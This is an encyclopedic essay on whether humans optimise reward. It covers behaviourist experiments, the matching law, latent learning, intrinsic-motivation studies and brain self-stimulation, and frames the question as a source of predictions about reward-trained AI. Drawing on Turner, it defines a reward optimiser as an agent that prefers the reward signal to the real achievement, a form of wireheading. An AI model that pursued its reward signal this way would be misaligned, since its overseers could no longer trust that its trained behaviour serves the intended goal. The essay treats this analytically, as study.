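# Whether People Are Reward Optimisers: Evolved Reward, Open-Ended Thought and Predictions About AI

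## What it would mean for people to optimise reward

In reinforcement learning, an animal, a person or a computer program adjusts its behaviour according to a numerical score of its results. The idea grew out of animal experiments in psychology. Neuroscientists later used it to model parts of the brain, and engineers now train many AI systems with it. Its success has encouraged the view that evolution gave people brain circuits that score some events as good and others as bad, and that these scores produce human behaviour. Critics hold that people create and choose aims that these scores do not determine. The disagreement matters for AI because theorists on both sides cite people as the precedent when they predict what a system trained by reward will pursue.

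A parent gives up sleep and an evening with friends to sit up all night with a feverish child. Someone who thinks people optimise reward would say that ancestors who found a sick child's crying painful and its recovery a relief left more surviving descendants, so parents today find care rewarding and neglect unbearable. On this view, the parent is just choosing the less unpleasant night. An opponent would answer that the parent wants the child to get well, would want this even if it brought no relief, and may have decided long ago, against inclination, what sort of parent to be.

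The parent's behaviour is consistent with both explanations. May (2011), in *Psychological Egoism*, makes the same point about a woman who risks her life to save a man from a burning building. An egoist can still hold that she ultimately seeks her own benefit, whether or not she is aware of it. Appealing to evolution doesn't settle the question either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* reports an argument by Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson that natural selection might well have given parents an ultimate desire for their offspring's welfare, meaning one they do not hold merely as a means to satisfying another desire. Such a desire would be unselfish even though it helped spread the parent's genes.

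### Selection, learning and choice

Part of the confusion comes from treating three processes as one. Natural selection works on genes over many generations and favours fitness, or success in passing those genes on. Learning changes one individual's dispositions over seconds or years, in response to what followed earlier actions. In deliberate choice, the parent compares tonight's options based on what they now believe and care about.

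Gęsiarz and Crockett's theory of helping, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, assigns each process its own control system. A Pavlovian system produces behaviour that worked in the evolutionary past, a habitual system repeats what worked in the individual's own past, and a goal-directed system selects behaviour based on its possible consequences in the present situation. On this account, the parent might get out of bed at the first cry because of an innate disposition, fetch the thermometer out of habit, and cancel a morning meeting after deliberation.

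The behaviourist B. F. Skinner also counted three sources of behaviour, but his third was different, and he did not list deliberate choice separately. In a passage reproduced in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Upon Further Reflection. Chapter 4* (2020), he called human behaviour the joint product of natural selection, reinforcement during life, and the special reinforcement that an evolved social environment maintains.

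Fitness is also hard to learn from. Juechems and Summerfield point out in *Where does value come from?* that saying behaviour evolved to maximise fitness does not explain how an animal could learn which of its actions raise or lower it. Parents cannot sense how many descendants they will have, so behavioural scientists suppose that animals learn from signals they can sense, such as crying, warmth and relief.

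### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

In the standard mathematical setting, an agent in some state takes an action, arrives in a new state and receives a number, the reward signal. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. The reward function is the rule that determines how much reward each event produces. Primary reward is reward triggered by events the genome specifies, such as sweet taste or relief from pain. Money is not a primary reward. *Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) gives the example of a twenty-dollar bill, which has value only because it leads a person to expect reward.

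An agent's value function estimates the total future reward to expect from a situation, while reward concerns only the step just taken. Sitting at someone's bedside at three in the morning can therefore be low in reward and high in value.

An ideal agent chooses the policy that maximises expected discounted reward:

E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …]

Here R₁, R₂ and R₃ are the rewards at successive steps, E is the probability-weighted average over possible outcomes, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

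Suppose, with invented numbers, that sitting up gives the parent a reward of −1 in each half of the night and that the child's recovery in the morning gives a reward of 10. If the parent stays at the bedside giving fluids and medicine, the probability of recovery is 0.8, so the expected reward in the morning is 8. With γ at 0.9, the total is −1 + 0.9 × (−1) + 0.81 × 8 = 4.58. Going to bed gives +1 in each half of the night but lowers the probability of recovery to 0.2, for a total of 1 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 2 = 3.52. The reward-maximising parent therefore sits up. With γ at 0.5, the totals become 0.5 for sitting up and 2 for going to bed, so a parent with the same reward function goes to sleep. An observer who saw only the sleeping parent could not tell whether the parent got little reward from the child's recovery or heavily discounted later rewards.

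An agent's policy can maximise the expected sum of rewards without the agent ever representing that sum, so describing people as maximising reward does not imply that reward is their motive. Nobody writes a reward function for a person as an engineer does for a machine, so what plays the role of reward in people is an open question. The reward hypothesis, which holds that all goals can be understood as maximising the expected sum of one numerical signal, is a broader claim and has formal limits.

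### Four claims about reward

The statement that people optimise reward can mean at least four things:

- The fit claim: some reward function exists that the person's behaviour maximises.
- The shaping claim: reward signals shaped the person's motives.
- The event claim: the person pursues the events that cause reward, such as the child's recovery.
- The signal claim: the person pursues the reward signal itself, and wants the recovery as a way of getting it.

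The fit claim is the hardest to refute because some reward function fits any policy, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's skill, bias and irrationality. For any policy, they build a reward function that assigns 1 to the action the policy prescribes in each state and 0 to every other action. A greedy planner, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, then reproduces the policy exactly. Such a function would reward the parent for sitting up, or for going out dancing if the parent had done that instead.

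Two more pairs of reward function and planner fit the behaviour equally well. One combines a reward of zero for everything with a planner that outputs the observed behaviour regardless of reward. The other reverses the sign of the reward function built to fit the behaviour and adds a planner that always picks the action with the lowest reward. The devoted parent's behaviour is therefore consistent with a parent who hates the child and always acts against their own wishes.

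Further observation would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the policy completely. They argue that a preference for simple explanations would not rule out the contrived pairs either, because those pairs are among the simplest available, as measured by the length of the shortest computer program that describes them. This part of the argument is not a full proof, because it depends on the choice of programming language, and they concede that it fails in some artificial languages. They conclude that an observer needs assumptions about what counts as rational or reasonable, which behaviour alone cannot supply.

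An observer can infer more about a person's reward function if they can assume that the person acts optimally. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that a constant reward function still makes every behaviour optimal. But they show that watching an optimal agent in a small number of well-chosen environments can in some cases remove all the ambiguity except harmless changes such as rescaling. People are not optimal agents, so this result is less helpful for inferring their rewards. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider it practically impossible to capture the true relation between human preferences and behaviour in a simple model. They work out how far behaviour can depart from the standard models before the inferred reward function goes wrong.

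Without restrictions, the fit claim is consistent with both the parent who stays and the parent who leaves, so it can't predict which a parent will do. To make it testable, its defender has to require that the reward function contain only primary rewards, for example, that it stay the same across situations, and that it be paired with a fairly competent planner. Then a person who knowingly gave up food, comfort and company for no later gain in any of them would be evidence against the claim.

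The shaping claim is about a person's history of reward, so a motive that arose without any relevant reward would count against it, as would a motive that stayed the same however that history varied. Such motives are hard to identify because it seems hard to obtain a complete record of anyone's rewards. In work by Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello, for example, children of about 18 months will cross a room unprompted to pick up a clothespin that an experimenter has dropped, even if they have to leave a new toy, and there is some evidence that rewarding them for helping weakens the inclination. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that adults may have rewarded these children for helping long before they reached the laboratory. Reward almost certainly shapes some human motives, but the claim that it shapes all of them is much stronger. If that claim concerns learning within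 one life, a single innate desire for another person's welfare would falsify it.

The shaping claim does not imply the signal claim, though people often infer one from the other. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) gives the example of a person who eats pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in the brain, and the brain's learning process strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it. Most of those thoughts were about the nearby shop, the friends and the slice on the plate, and hardly any were about reward, so the person mainly becomes more interested in pizza and company. The philosophers Piccinini and Schulz, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, similarly hold that a desire for someone else's welfare acquired through reward has a selfish source but is still a desire for the other person's welfare.

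Testing the event claim requires knowing in advance which events cause reward. Juechems and Summerfield note that people work tirelessly to win a race, solve a puzzle or climb a mountain when the only apparent reward is finishing, and continue even when they know they will lose more than they gain. This behaviour is hard to explain if the only rewarding events are those the genome specifies. A defender of the claim can reply that completion is itself a rewarding event, which is fair if there is independent support for it, such as a measured brain response or a correct prediction about another task. If the only evidence for a completion reward is that people complete things, the event claim is no different from the fit claim.

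The signal claim is the most specific of the four and the easiest to test. Turner defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers reward without the usual achievement to the achievement without reward. The parent, for example, might have to choose between a drug that gives all the relief of the child's recovery while the child stays ill, and a recovery that the parent will never hear about. Most parents would presumably choose the recovery. With pizza, people may well choose the reward, and Turner thinks most would take the pleasure without the pizza unless they were really hungry. He adds that he does not know how pleasure relates to the brain's learning signals. This matters because a person who pursues pleasure is a reward optimiser in the strict sense only if the two coincide. Human cases of wireheading, in which a person produces the signal directly, are more relevant to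 the claim.

Experiments by the psychologist Daniel Batson come near to offering the parent's choice in a laboratory. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, students watched what they took to be a live broadcast of a woman, Elaine, receiving uncomfortable electric shocks, and then had the chance to take her place. Some were free to leave if they refused; others would have to watch eight more trials. Batson varied empathy by making Elaine's values look similar to the student's own or very different. If people help only to end their own distress, those who can walk away should mostly walk away. The students who felt strong empathy tended to help even when leaving was easy. (In a later version with shocks described as "clearly painful but not harmful", even empathic students helped less when they could escape.)

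The egoist can reasonably reply that leaving the room may offer no relief, since nobody who left their own mother in distress would expect to stop thinking about her once outside. Stocks and colleagues tested this in 2009 by varying how easily participants expected to put the victim out of mind. Empathy still went with helping when they expected it to be easy. Together these results count against one version of the signal claim, in which the signal is relief from one's own distress. They do not exclude every selfish motive. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions that nobody has systematically tested fear of divine punishment. Nor do the results count against the shaping claim, because years of reward could have produced a sincere concern for Elaine.

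### Three senses of "open-ended"

The opposing view, that people are open-ended, is also ambiguous. It may mean that there is no limit to what people can understand. It may mean that they choose their own aims, including some that neither their genes nor their upbringing determined. Or it may mean that human culture keeps producing new things without reaching a limit.

The cultural sense has the most developed scientific literature. In *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, Morgan and Feldman (2024) compare human culture with animal cultures and with biological inheritance outside the genes, and conclude that accumulation is not unique to people. ASU News' *What makes human culture unique?* (2024) gives animal examples, including leafcutter ant queens, which have carried fungus from their mothers' colonies for so many millions of years that it now differs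 genetically from wild fungus, and humpback whale songs, which spread between groups and grow more complex. Morgan claims that such systems eventually stop developing and that human culture need not. *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022) describes a similar property: cultural solutions need not stay stuck at a local optimum, where every small change makes things worse.

Morgan also uses "open-ended" to describe a mental capacity, which he thinks explains why human culture is open-ended. People can hold long sequences of nested subgoals in mind, as he does when he makes his sons' breakfast. ASU News reports his hypothesis that this lets them imagine and carry out a practically unlimited range of behaviour. The hypothesis is about what people can think and do, not what they want. Nested subgoals are also familiar in reinforcement learning, where an early step has value because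 of what it leads to.

Unlimited understanding and endless cultural novelty are both compatible with each of the four claims about reward. An agent that cared only about its reward signal could still have excellent reasons to understand physics, and a society of such agents might never stop inventing new foods, games and drugs. Anyone who argues that the growth of science disproves the signal claim therefore needs a further premise about why people do science.

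The claims differ in whether they allow people to choose their own ultimate aims. If the signal claim holds for everything a person does, no one ever chooses an ultimate aim, and a person who resolves to prove a theorem or raise a child well has only found another means to the same end. The event claim conflicts with self-chosen aims if the list of rewarding events is innate and fixed. If people can add to the list, the two are compatible, and the question becomes how an addition gets its value. The fit claim is compatible with self-chosen aims.

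The shaping claim is the difficult case. Reward may have shaped even the habits of thought a person uses to examine and reject earlier motives. A defender of self-chosen aims can accept this, just as one can accept that teachers shaped a mathematician without supposing that they determined which theorems she proved. The two views differ only on whether a person's history of reward also determined which aims would survive the examination.

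## Behaviourism and the findings that limited it, 1898 to 1975

Experimental psychologists defended a very strong version of the shaping claim long before anyone wrote down a reward function. In 1898 the American psychologist Edward Thorndike reported experiments in which he shut hungry cats in crates with food outside and timed how long they took to work the latch. The cats clawed and pushed at everything until something opened the door. Their times fell gradually over repeated trials, without the sudden drop that might be expected if a cat had understood the latch. Thorndike concluded that each success had strengthened the movement that produced it.

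In *Animal Intelligence*, Thorndike (1911) turned this into the law of effect. When an animal makes several responses in the same situation, those closely followed by satisfaction become more firmly connected with the situation and more likely to recur. Discomfort weakens the connection. He added a law of exercise, under which repetition alone also strengthens a connection, and claimed that the two laws account for all learning, including imitation and reasoning. He applied them even to speech, arguing that a baby babbles by instinct, adults reward the sounds that resemble words, and the baby learns to make those sounds on the right occasions.

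Thorndike's law of effect describes how connections change, and it applies whether or not a cat wants or expects satisfaction. He defined a satisfying state as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to reach or keep. A researcher can check this before any learning takes place, so the law is falsifiable. He did not equate satisfaction with biological benefit, and he listed excitement, overeating and drunkenness among the strongest human satisfiers.

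From the 1930s, B. F. Skinner made the approach more precise. He studied operants, behaviours that act on the surroundings, such as a rat pressing a lever. In *The Experimental Analysis of Behavior*, published in American Scientist, he argued that reflexes mostly regulate an organism's internal workings and cannot account for how it gets what it needs from the world. His alternative was operant conditioning, in which presenting a reinforcing stimulus after an operant increases the operant's strength (Skinner, 1938, quoted in McDowell, 1982). He measured strength by the rate of responding.

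Skinner defined a reinforcer as any event that raises the rate of the responses it follows. This definition can seem circular, because saying that food reinforces lever-pressing then means only that pressing increases when food follows it. Paul Meehl gave the standard answer in 1950. He argued that an event that reinforces one response should reinforce others too, so a researcher can identify a reinforcer in one task and make a prediction about another task that could turn out to be false.

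### Matching without maximising

If reinforcement controls behaviour, it should be possible to say how much behaviour a given amount of reinforcement produces. Herrnstein (1961), in *Relative and absolute strength of response as a function of frequency*, gave pigeons two keys to peck. Each key had a timer that made food available at irregular intervals, and the next peck on that key collected it. The pigeons divided their pecks between the keys in about the same proportion as the food they received from each:

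B₁ / (B₁ + B₂) = r₁ / (r₁ + r₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the rates of pecking on the two keys, and r₁ and r₂ are the rates of food delivery. If the left key delivers food 30 times an hour and the right key 10 times, this matching law predicts that 30/40, or 75%, of the pecks will go to the left. Tufts University's *The organization of choice behavior* plots data from individual birds, and the points lie close to the line the law predicts.

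Herrnstein later extended the law to a single response, B = k·r / (r + rₑ), where B is the response rate, k is the highest possible response rate, r is the reinforcement the response earns, and rₑ is the reinforcement available from everything else the animal could do. If k is 60 presses a minute and pressing earns food 30 times an hour, a rat will press 45 times a minute in a barren cage where rₑ is 10, but only 15 times a minute in a rich one where rₑ is 90. As McDowell explains, the equation also implies that extra reinforcement adds more behaviour when reinforcement is scarce than when it is plentiful.

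These results do not show that animals get as much food as they can. With two timers, matching happens to come close to the maximum, because food that has become available stays available until the bird returns. To distinguish matching from maximising, experimenters replaced one timer with a ratio schedule, which delivers food after a varying number of pecks, however much time has passed.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a pigeon pecks once a second and that the ratio key delivers food on average once every 60 pecks, or 60 times for each hour spent pecking it. The timer key makes food available 30 times an hour, and the pigeon can collect nearly all of it with short, frequent visits. A pigeon that spends 90% of its time on the ratio key gets 54 deliveries an hour there and nearly 30 from the timer key, for a total of over 80. A pigeon that matches has to split its time evenly,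 so that each key takes half its time and supplies half its food. It gets 30 deliveries an hour from each key, or 60 in total.

Herrnstein and Gene Heyman tested pigeons on this kind of combination in 1979, and the birds came much closer to matching than to maximising. James Mazur reported in 1981 that pigeons kept matching under a different arrangement, even though they lost a good deal of food by doing so. On schedules that give food only when an animal waits a minimum time between responses, rats and pigeons also tend to get less food than they could because they respond too soon.

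Herrnstein proposed that animals gradually shift towards whichever option currently gives more reward per minute spent on it, a process he named melioration. In the example, the pigeon that spends only 10% of its time on the timer key gets nearly 300 rewards per hour spent there, compared with 60 on the ratio key. It therefore shifts towards the timer key until both keys yield 60 an hour, without ever comparing the total rewards from different ways of dividing its time.

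Howard Rachlin and other defenders of maximisation replied that the pigeon may be maximising something broader than food, including leisure. This is possible, but unless they measure the value of leisure separately, their reply reduces to the fit claim. The simpler reading is that the birds' choices depend on reward in a lawful way but do not maximise it.

### Learning a maze without food

Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik challenged a different part of the theory in 1930. They ran three groups of hungry rats through a maze once a day. One group always found food at the end, one never did, and a third found food only from day 11. If reward has to strengthen each correct turn, the third group should have started learning on day 11 and improved gradually, as the first group had.

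Instead their performance improved almost at once. According to Ormrod (2008), they caught up with the rats that had received food from the start and then surpassed them. They had evidently been learning the maze all along without a reason to show it. Psychologists call this latent learning. Tolman proposed that the rats had formed a cognitive map, an internal representation of the maze that they could use once there was food to reach.

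Ormrod notes that the rats without food also improved somewhat during the first ten days. A behaviourist could argue that leaving the maze or exploring it may have been a small reward. That might explain the slow early improvement, but it does less to explain why behaviour changed so much after the first meals, when food had hardly had time to strengthen a long series of turns one by one.

*Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) describes an experiment that provides cleaner evidence. Experimenters trained thirsty animals that did not lack salt to press a lever, some for water and some for a salt solution. When the experimenters later deprived them of salt, the animals that had worked for the salt solution pressed more eagerly, even though the lever now produced nothing. They had learned that the lever delivered salt before they had any need for it.

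These results refute the idea that animals learn only through reward strengthening their responses. They are consistent with reward leading animals to use what they have learned. Dolan and Dayan connect Tolman's map with model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns how its actions change the world and then searches possible futures for those with the most reward. Such an agent would behave much as the late-fed rats did. Thorndike's mechanism still describes habit. After moderate training, rats press a lever less for a food that has since become unpalatable, but after long training on some schedules they keep pressing for it.

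### Raccoons, pigs and sweet water

Keller and Marian Breland, former students of Skinner, left the laboratory to train animals commercially for zoos, fairs and television. By 1961 they had conditioned more than 6,000 animals of 38 species, mostly with success. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes some of their failures.

A raccoon had to pick up two coins and drop them into a metal box to get food. It had learned to do this with one coin, though it was reluctant to let go. With two, it spent minutes at a time rubbing them together and dipping them into the box without releasing them, and the rubbing increased although it never earned any food. Pigs learned to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank and did it briskly for weeks. Then they began to drop the coins on the way, push them along the ground with their snouts and toss them in the air. Making a pig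 hungrier did not help. The pig eventually took about ten minutes to move four coins about six feet, and no longer earned enough to eat in a day.

The Brelands called this instinctive drift. Raccoons rub and wash their food and pigs root for theirs, and the trained behaviour drifted towards these instinctive patterns even when this delayed or prevented reward. The Brelands blamed three assumptions of behaviourist theory: that an animal enters the laboratory as a blank slate, that differences between species hardly matter, and that all responses are about equally easy to condition to all stimuli. Marian Breland later recalled, in CattleDog Publishing's *Marian Breland Bailey Interprets Misbehavior of Organisms*, that behaviour analysts, at first including Skinner, saw the paper as a desertion.

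The pig was ravenous and going short of food, so it is hard to argue that it rooted simply because rooting was more rewarding than food. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) thought the process looked more like Pavlovian conditioning, in which an animal begins to treat a neutral object that regularly precedes food somewhat as it treats food. On this account, the raccoon washes the coin because the coin comes before food, not because food has reinforced the washing. David and Harriet Williams had isolated the effect in 1969. They lit a key shortly before giving pigeons food and cancelled the food whenever a bird pecked the key. Many of the pigeons still pecked it on trial after trial.

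John Garcia's work showed that even laboratory rats do not connect just any event with any consequence. While studying low doses of radiation, he noticed by chance that rats drank less in the radiation chamber, where the water came from plastic bottles, but not at home, where the bottles were glass. He suspected that the rats had come to dislike the taste of plastic.

Garcia and Koelling (1966), in *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, tested the idea by giving rats sweetened water from a spout that set off light and noise at each lick. They then made some rats ill with radiation or a lithium injection, and shocked the feet of others. They later presented the taste separately from the light and noise. Rats that had been ill avoided the sweet taste much more than the light and noise, while shocked rats did the reverse. This crossover rules out the explanations that tastes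 are just easier to learn about or that illness is just a stronger punishment. Garcia (1981) recalled that several journals rejected the paper, with some reviewers objecting that it used too many treatments and others that it used too few.

A more serious criticism is that the experiment had no control groups, as Domjan (2015) points out in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*. Illness might have made rats wary of tastes in general for a while, and shock might have made them wary of lights and noises, without any learned connection. Domjan and Van Miller found that such effects exist but fade within hours. In 1981 they gave each rat a single trial that paired either a light or a taste with either illness or shock. The next day they gave it whichever of illness or shock it had missed, so that all these rats had experienced both. Days later, the rats almost completely avoided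 a light that had been paired with shock and a taste that had been paired with illness, but showed no sign of having learned the other two pairings.

Garcia also found that rats can learn a taste aversion when illness begins hours after drinking. Thorndike had thought that a cat would almost certainly never learn to work a latch if the door opened 500 seconds later. But he had allowed that some responses might connect with some situations more readily than others. The evidence for biological constraints on conditioning therefore counts more against his successors' idea of one uniform learning process than against his own law. It also limits what anyone can infer from a list of primary rewards, because two animals with the same reward function could learn different things from the same experience if their genes made different connections easy.

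### Chomsky on "reinforcement"

Skinner extended operant conditioning to language in *Verbal Behavior* (1957). He wanted to identify the variables that control what people say and to describe them entirely in terms such as stimulus, reinforcement and deprivation. The linguist Noam Chomsky attacked the project in *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior* (1959), and later explained that he had meant to criticise behaviourist speculation about higher mental processes in general.

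Chomsky argued that Skinner's terms have a clear meaning in the laboratory, where an experimenter can point to the lever, the pellet and the rising count of presses, but lose it outside. Skinner proposed that someone who looks at a painting and says "Dutch" is responding to subtle properties of the painting. But the same person might have said that it clashed with the wallpaper or was hanging too low. Skinner would then have to name a different property as the stimulus, and he could identify it only after hearing the remark.

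Chomsky also criticised Skinner's use of "reinforcement". Skinner wrote that people talk to themselves because of the reinforcement they receive, and that a writer may find reinforcement in readers who will come along much later. Chomsky objected that a reinforcer of this kind need not reach the person, or even exist, as long as the person imagines it or hopes for it. Calling it reinforcing then adds nothing to saying that the person wants or likes it. Skinner's terms covered very little of what people say when he used them literally, and when he stretched them to cover more, they became everyday talk about wishes and beliefs that only sounded more scientific.

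Chomsky argued that speakers bring complex capacities of their own to learning, and that no one could predict speech even roughly without studying those capacities first. He did not deny that past reinforcement affects people. In a 1967 preface he wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had tried to answer his criticisms.

Kenneth MacCorquodale answered Chomsky in 1970. He argued that *Verbal Behavior* put forward a hypothesis, that the principles found in the laboratory also hold for speech, and that a hypothesis is not false just because nobody has tested it yet. He also complained that Chomsky had held Skinner responsible for other behaviourists' doctrines, such as the idea that all reinforcement works by reducing a bodily drive. The same painting can prompt different remarks, he argued, because many variables act on a speaker at once, including the listener and the speaker's history. An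 experimenter could in principle vary them one at a time.

MacCorquodale was right that Chomsky had not refuted Skinner's hypothesis, and the dispute gives no evidence that reward fails to shape speech. But MacCorquodale's defence does not solve the main problem, which is that Skinner had no way to identify the reinforcer before a person spoke. A reinforcer identified only afterwards explains speech no better than Armstrong and Mindermann's contrived reward functions explain a parent's devotion.

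### Puzzles, play and pay

In 1950 Harry Harlow and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin gave rhesus monkeys a mechanical puzzle with a pin, a hook and a hasp. The monkeys repeatedly took it apart with no food or other external reward, and became quick and accurate over about two weeks. When the experimenters later put food in the puzzle, the monkeys got worse at it. Harlow proposed that monkeys have a drive to manipulate things, and that doing the puzzle was itself rewarding.

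Inferring that puzzles are reinforcing because monkeys do them may seem circular, like the explanations in *Verbal Behavior*. In *Toward Empirical Behavior Laws*, Premack (1959) supplied a way to check. He rejected the assumption that each species has a fixed set of reinforcing stimuli and argued that an activity an animal does more often, when both are freely available, will reinforce one it does less often. He let children choose between playing pinball and eating sweets. Those who had preferred pinball ate more sweets when eating earned them a turn at the machine, and those who had preferred sweets played more pinball when playing earned them sweets. Because he measured the preferences first, the prediction could have failed. By this standard, solving puzzles can be a reinforcer just as food can.

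The effect of paying people for an activity they already enjoy is harder to explain. In an experiment Edward Deci reported in 1971, 24 students worked on a puzzle made of interlocking blocks over three sessions. In the middle session he paid half of them a dollar for each pattern they completed. In every session he left the room for eight minutes, and an observer recorded how long each student kept working on the puzzle when free to read magazines instead. The paid students spent about 50 seconds less of this free time on the puzzle in the last session than in the first, while the others spent about 28 seconds more. With 12 students in each group, the difference fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

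Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett found a clearer effect in 1973 among nursery-school children who liked drawing. They promised some children a certificate for drawing, surprised others with the same certificate afterwards, and gave the rest nothing. A week or two later, the children promised the certificate spent about half as much of their free time drawing as either of the other groups. The certificate alone can't explain the difference, because the surprised children received it too.

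Behaviourists had a possible explanation for Deci's result. Rich reinforcement in one situation can make pigeons respond less in another, so paying people for one puzzle may make them work less on an unpaid one. Deci thought instead that payment makes people feel controlled by someone else, which reduces their intrinsic motivation, meaning their willingness to do something for its own sake. He expected praise to have the opposite effect when people learned from it that they were doing well. The findings on expected and unexpected certificates fit his account rather better.

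Researchers disputed for years whether the effect is general. Judy Cameron and W. David Pierce combined 96 experiments in 1994 and concluded that reward does not reduce intrinsic motivation overall. They found harm only where people expected a tangible reward and got it simply for doing the task. Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan responded in 1999 with a meta-analysis of 128 studies. They objected that Cameron and Pierce had included dull tasks, in which people had little interest to lose, and had merged conditions with opposite effects. Compared with control groups, people spent 0.40 standard deviations less time on the task in a free period when they had been rewarded for taking part, 0.36 less when they had been rewarded for finishing, and 0.28 less when the reward had depended on how well they did. Praise and other positive feedback increased the time by 0.33 standard deviations.

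Cameron and Pierce were not persuaded. In 2001 they published a further analysis with Katherine Banko, which again found harm only from particular kinds of tangible reward and found that rewards increased interest in dull tasks. The two sides agreed more than their papers' titles suggest. Both found that praise tends to increase interest and that an expected payment just for doing something interesting tends to reduce it. They disagreed mainly about payment for good performance, where the result depends on how one groups the studies.

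The experiments on payment refute a theory that counts only the rewards an experimenter hands out and adds them together. A theory that also counts curiosity, competence and freedom from control as rewarding is consistent with all of these results, provided its defenders identify those rewards independently, as Premack did with pinball. Adding such rewards does not easily explain why a pigeon keeps pecking when pecking cancels its food, and it probably does not easily explain why a pig goes hungry while it plays with a wooden coin. Instinct is the likely cause in both cases, so these findings do not support the idea that people choose their own aims.

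## Reward in the brain, from self-stimulation to prediction error, 1954 to 2026

Premack showed that a turn at pinball reinforced eating sweets, but he could not say what happened inside the child. In the early 1950s, James Olds accidentally found a way to study this at McGill University in Montreal. He was sending brief pulses of current through an electrode in a rat's brain as it explored an open field. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *James Olds* (1999), he noticed that the rat kept returning to the place where it had last received a pulse.

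### Rats that work for current

Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, reported that rats would press a lever when the only result was an electrical pulse to certain parts of the brain. In one early survey of 76 brain sites, rats worked to get the current at 36 and to avoid it at 11. According to *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*, a Macmillan textbook figure based on Olds's 1956 article, some of his rats pressed as often as 5,000 times an hour and went on for 24 hours without rest.

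Later experimenters found especially strong effects when they stimulated the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of nerve fibres that passes through the hypothalamus. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* describes rats that ran uphill over hurdles or endured foot shocks to reach the lever. It also includes an unpublished story about a macaque that would not let go of the control until a mechanic at the air-force base rigged up a landing-gear motor to pull it away. In 1965 Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy gave hungry rats one hour a day to press for food or for current. Some rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus pressed for current and starved.

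These rats look like reward optimisers in Turner's sense, because they reliably passed up food they badly needed for reward that came without the usual achievement. But if each pulse strengthens the pressing that produced it, the law of effect can explain this without the rats having any idea that their brains contain a reward signal. Self-stimulation is therefore strong evidence that reward shapes behaviour, but much weaker evidence that rats aim for the signal.

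Rats also tend to stop pressing the lever soon after the experimenter turns off the current, often sooner than they would if food stopped coming, and many need a free pulse before they start again. This suggests that each pulse may create an urge for the next one as well as rewarding the last press.

### The human cases

A few people have been able to stimulate their own brains and explain why they did. In the 1950s the psychiatrist Robert Heath began implanting electrodes in the brains of patients at Tulane University in New Orleans. According to Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain*, he hoped to find the biological source of disorders such as schizophrenia and perhaps cure them by stimulation.

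One of Heath's patients, who had narcolepsy, carried a stimulator that counted his button presses over seventeen weeks. HedWeb's *Toward a Psychocivilized Society*, an extract from a book by the physiologist José Delgado, says that the patient most often stimulated a point in the septal region, near the middle of the front part of the brain. He said this made him feel "good", as if he were building up to an orgasm, but he never reached one and often felt impatient and anxious. The stimulation also greatly relieved his narcolepsy, which gave him another reason to press the button. A second patient, who had epilepsy, reportedly pressed one button repeatedly because he felt he was about to recover an elusive memory, though he found this frustrating. *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (Heath, 1963) concluded from these two men that patients will stimulate themselves at high rates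 for reasons other than pleasure.

Heath's best-known patient, whom he called B-19, was a 24-year-old man with epilepsy, depression and a history of drug abuse. According to Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to "Cure" Homosexuality*, he was in police custody for possessing marijuana when he agreed to take part. *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male* (Moan and Heath, 1972) reported that stimulation brought him pleasure, euphoria, relaxation, confidence and sexual motivation. In one three-hour session he pressed the stimulation button about 1,500 times, and he protested when the experimenters disconnected him. They then used the stimulation to try to change his sexual orientation, which is a large part of why the work is now notorious.

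The most detailed case of compulsive use came from another group, Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, in *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (1986). Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes their report at length. A 48-year-old woman had an electrode implanted in her thalamus to treat chronic pain, and she discovered that it also produced erotic sensations. At her worst she stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. She developed a chronic sore on the finger she used to turn the dial, and tampered with the device to make the current stronger. The stimulation never brought her to orgasm, and it sometimes disturbed her heart rhythm. At times she begged others to limit her access to the stimulator, but each time she soon demanded it back. Portenoy and colleagues concluded that people can become addicted to deep brain stimulation. Mind Hacks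 also mentions a 2005 report of a man with Parkinson's disease who came to like the morphine-like sensation he got from switching his device on and off.

This is weak evidence about people in general, because it comes from a handful of seriously ill patients, with electrodes in different places and no comparison groups. The experimenters chose what to record and publish, and B-19 could not easily refuse them. *When "altering brain function" becomes "mind control"* (Koivuniemi and Otto, 2014) discusses a 1963 experiment by Heath's group on a man with electrodes in eight brain structures. The published paper called him "clearly nonnormal" and did not state that he consented. *The Tulane electrical brain stimulation program* (Baumeister, 2000) notes that public accounts of the programme were almost uniformly admiring for nearly twenty years, until sharp criticism began in the early 1970s.

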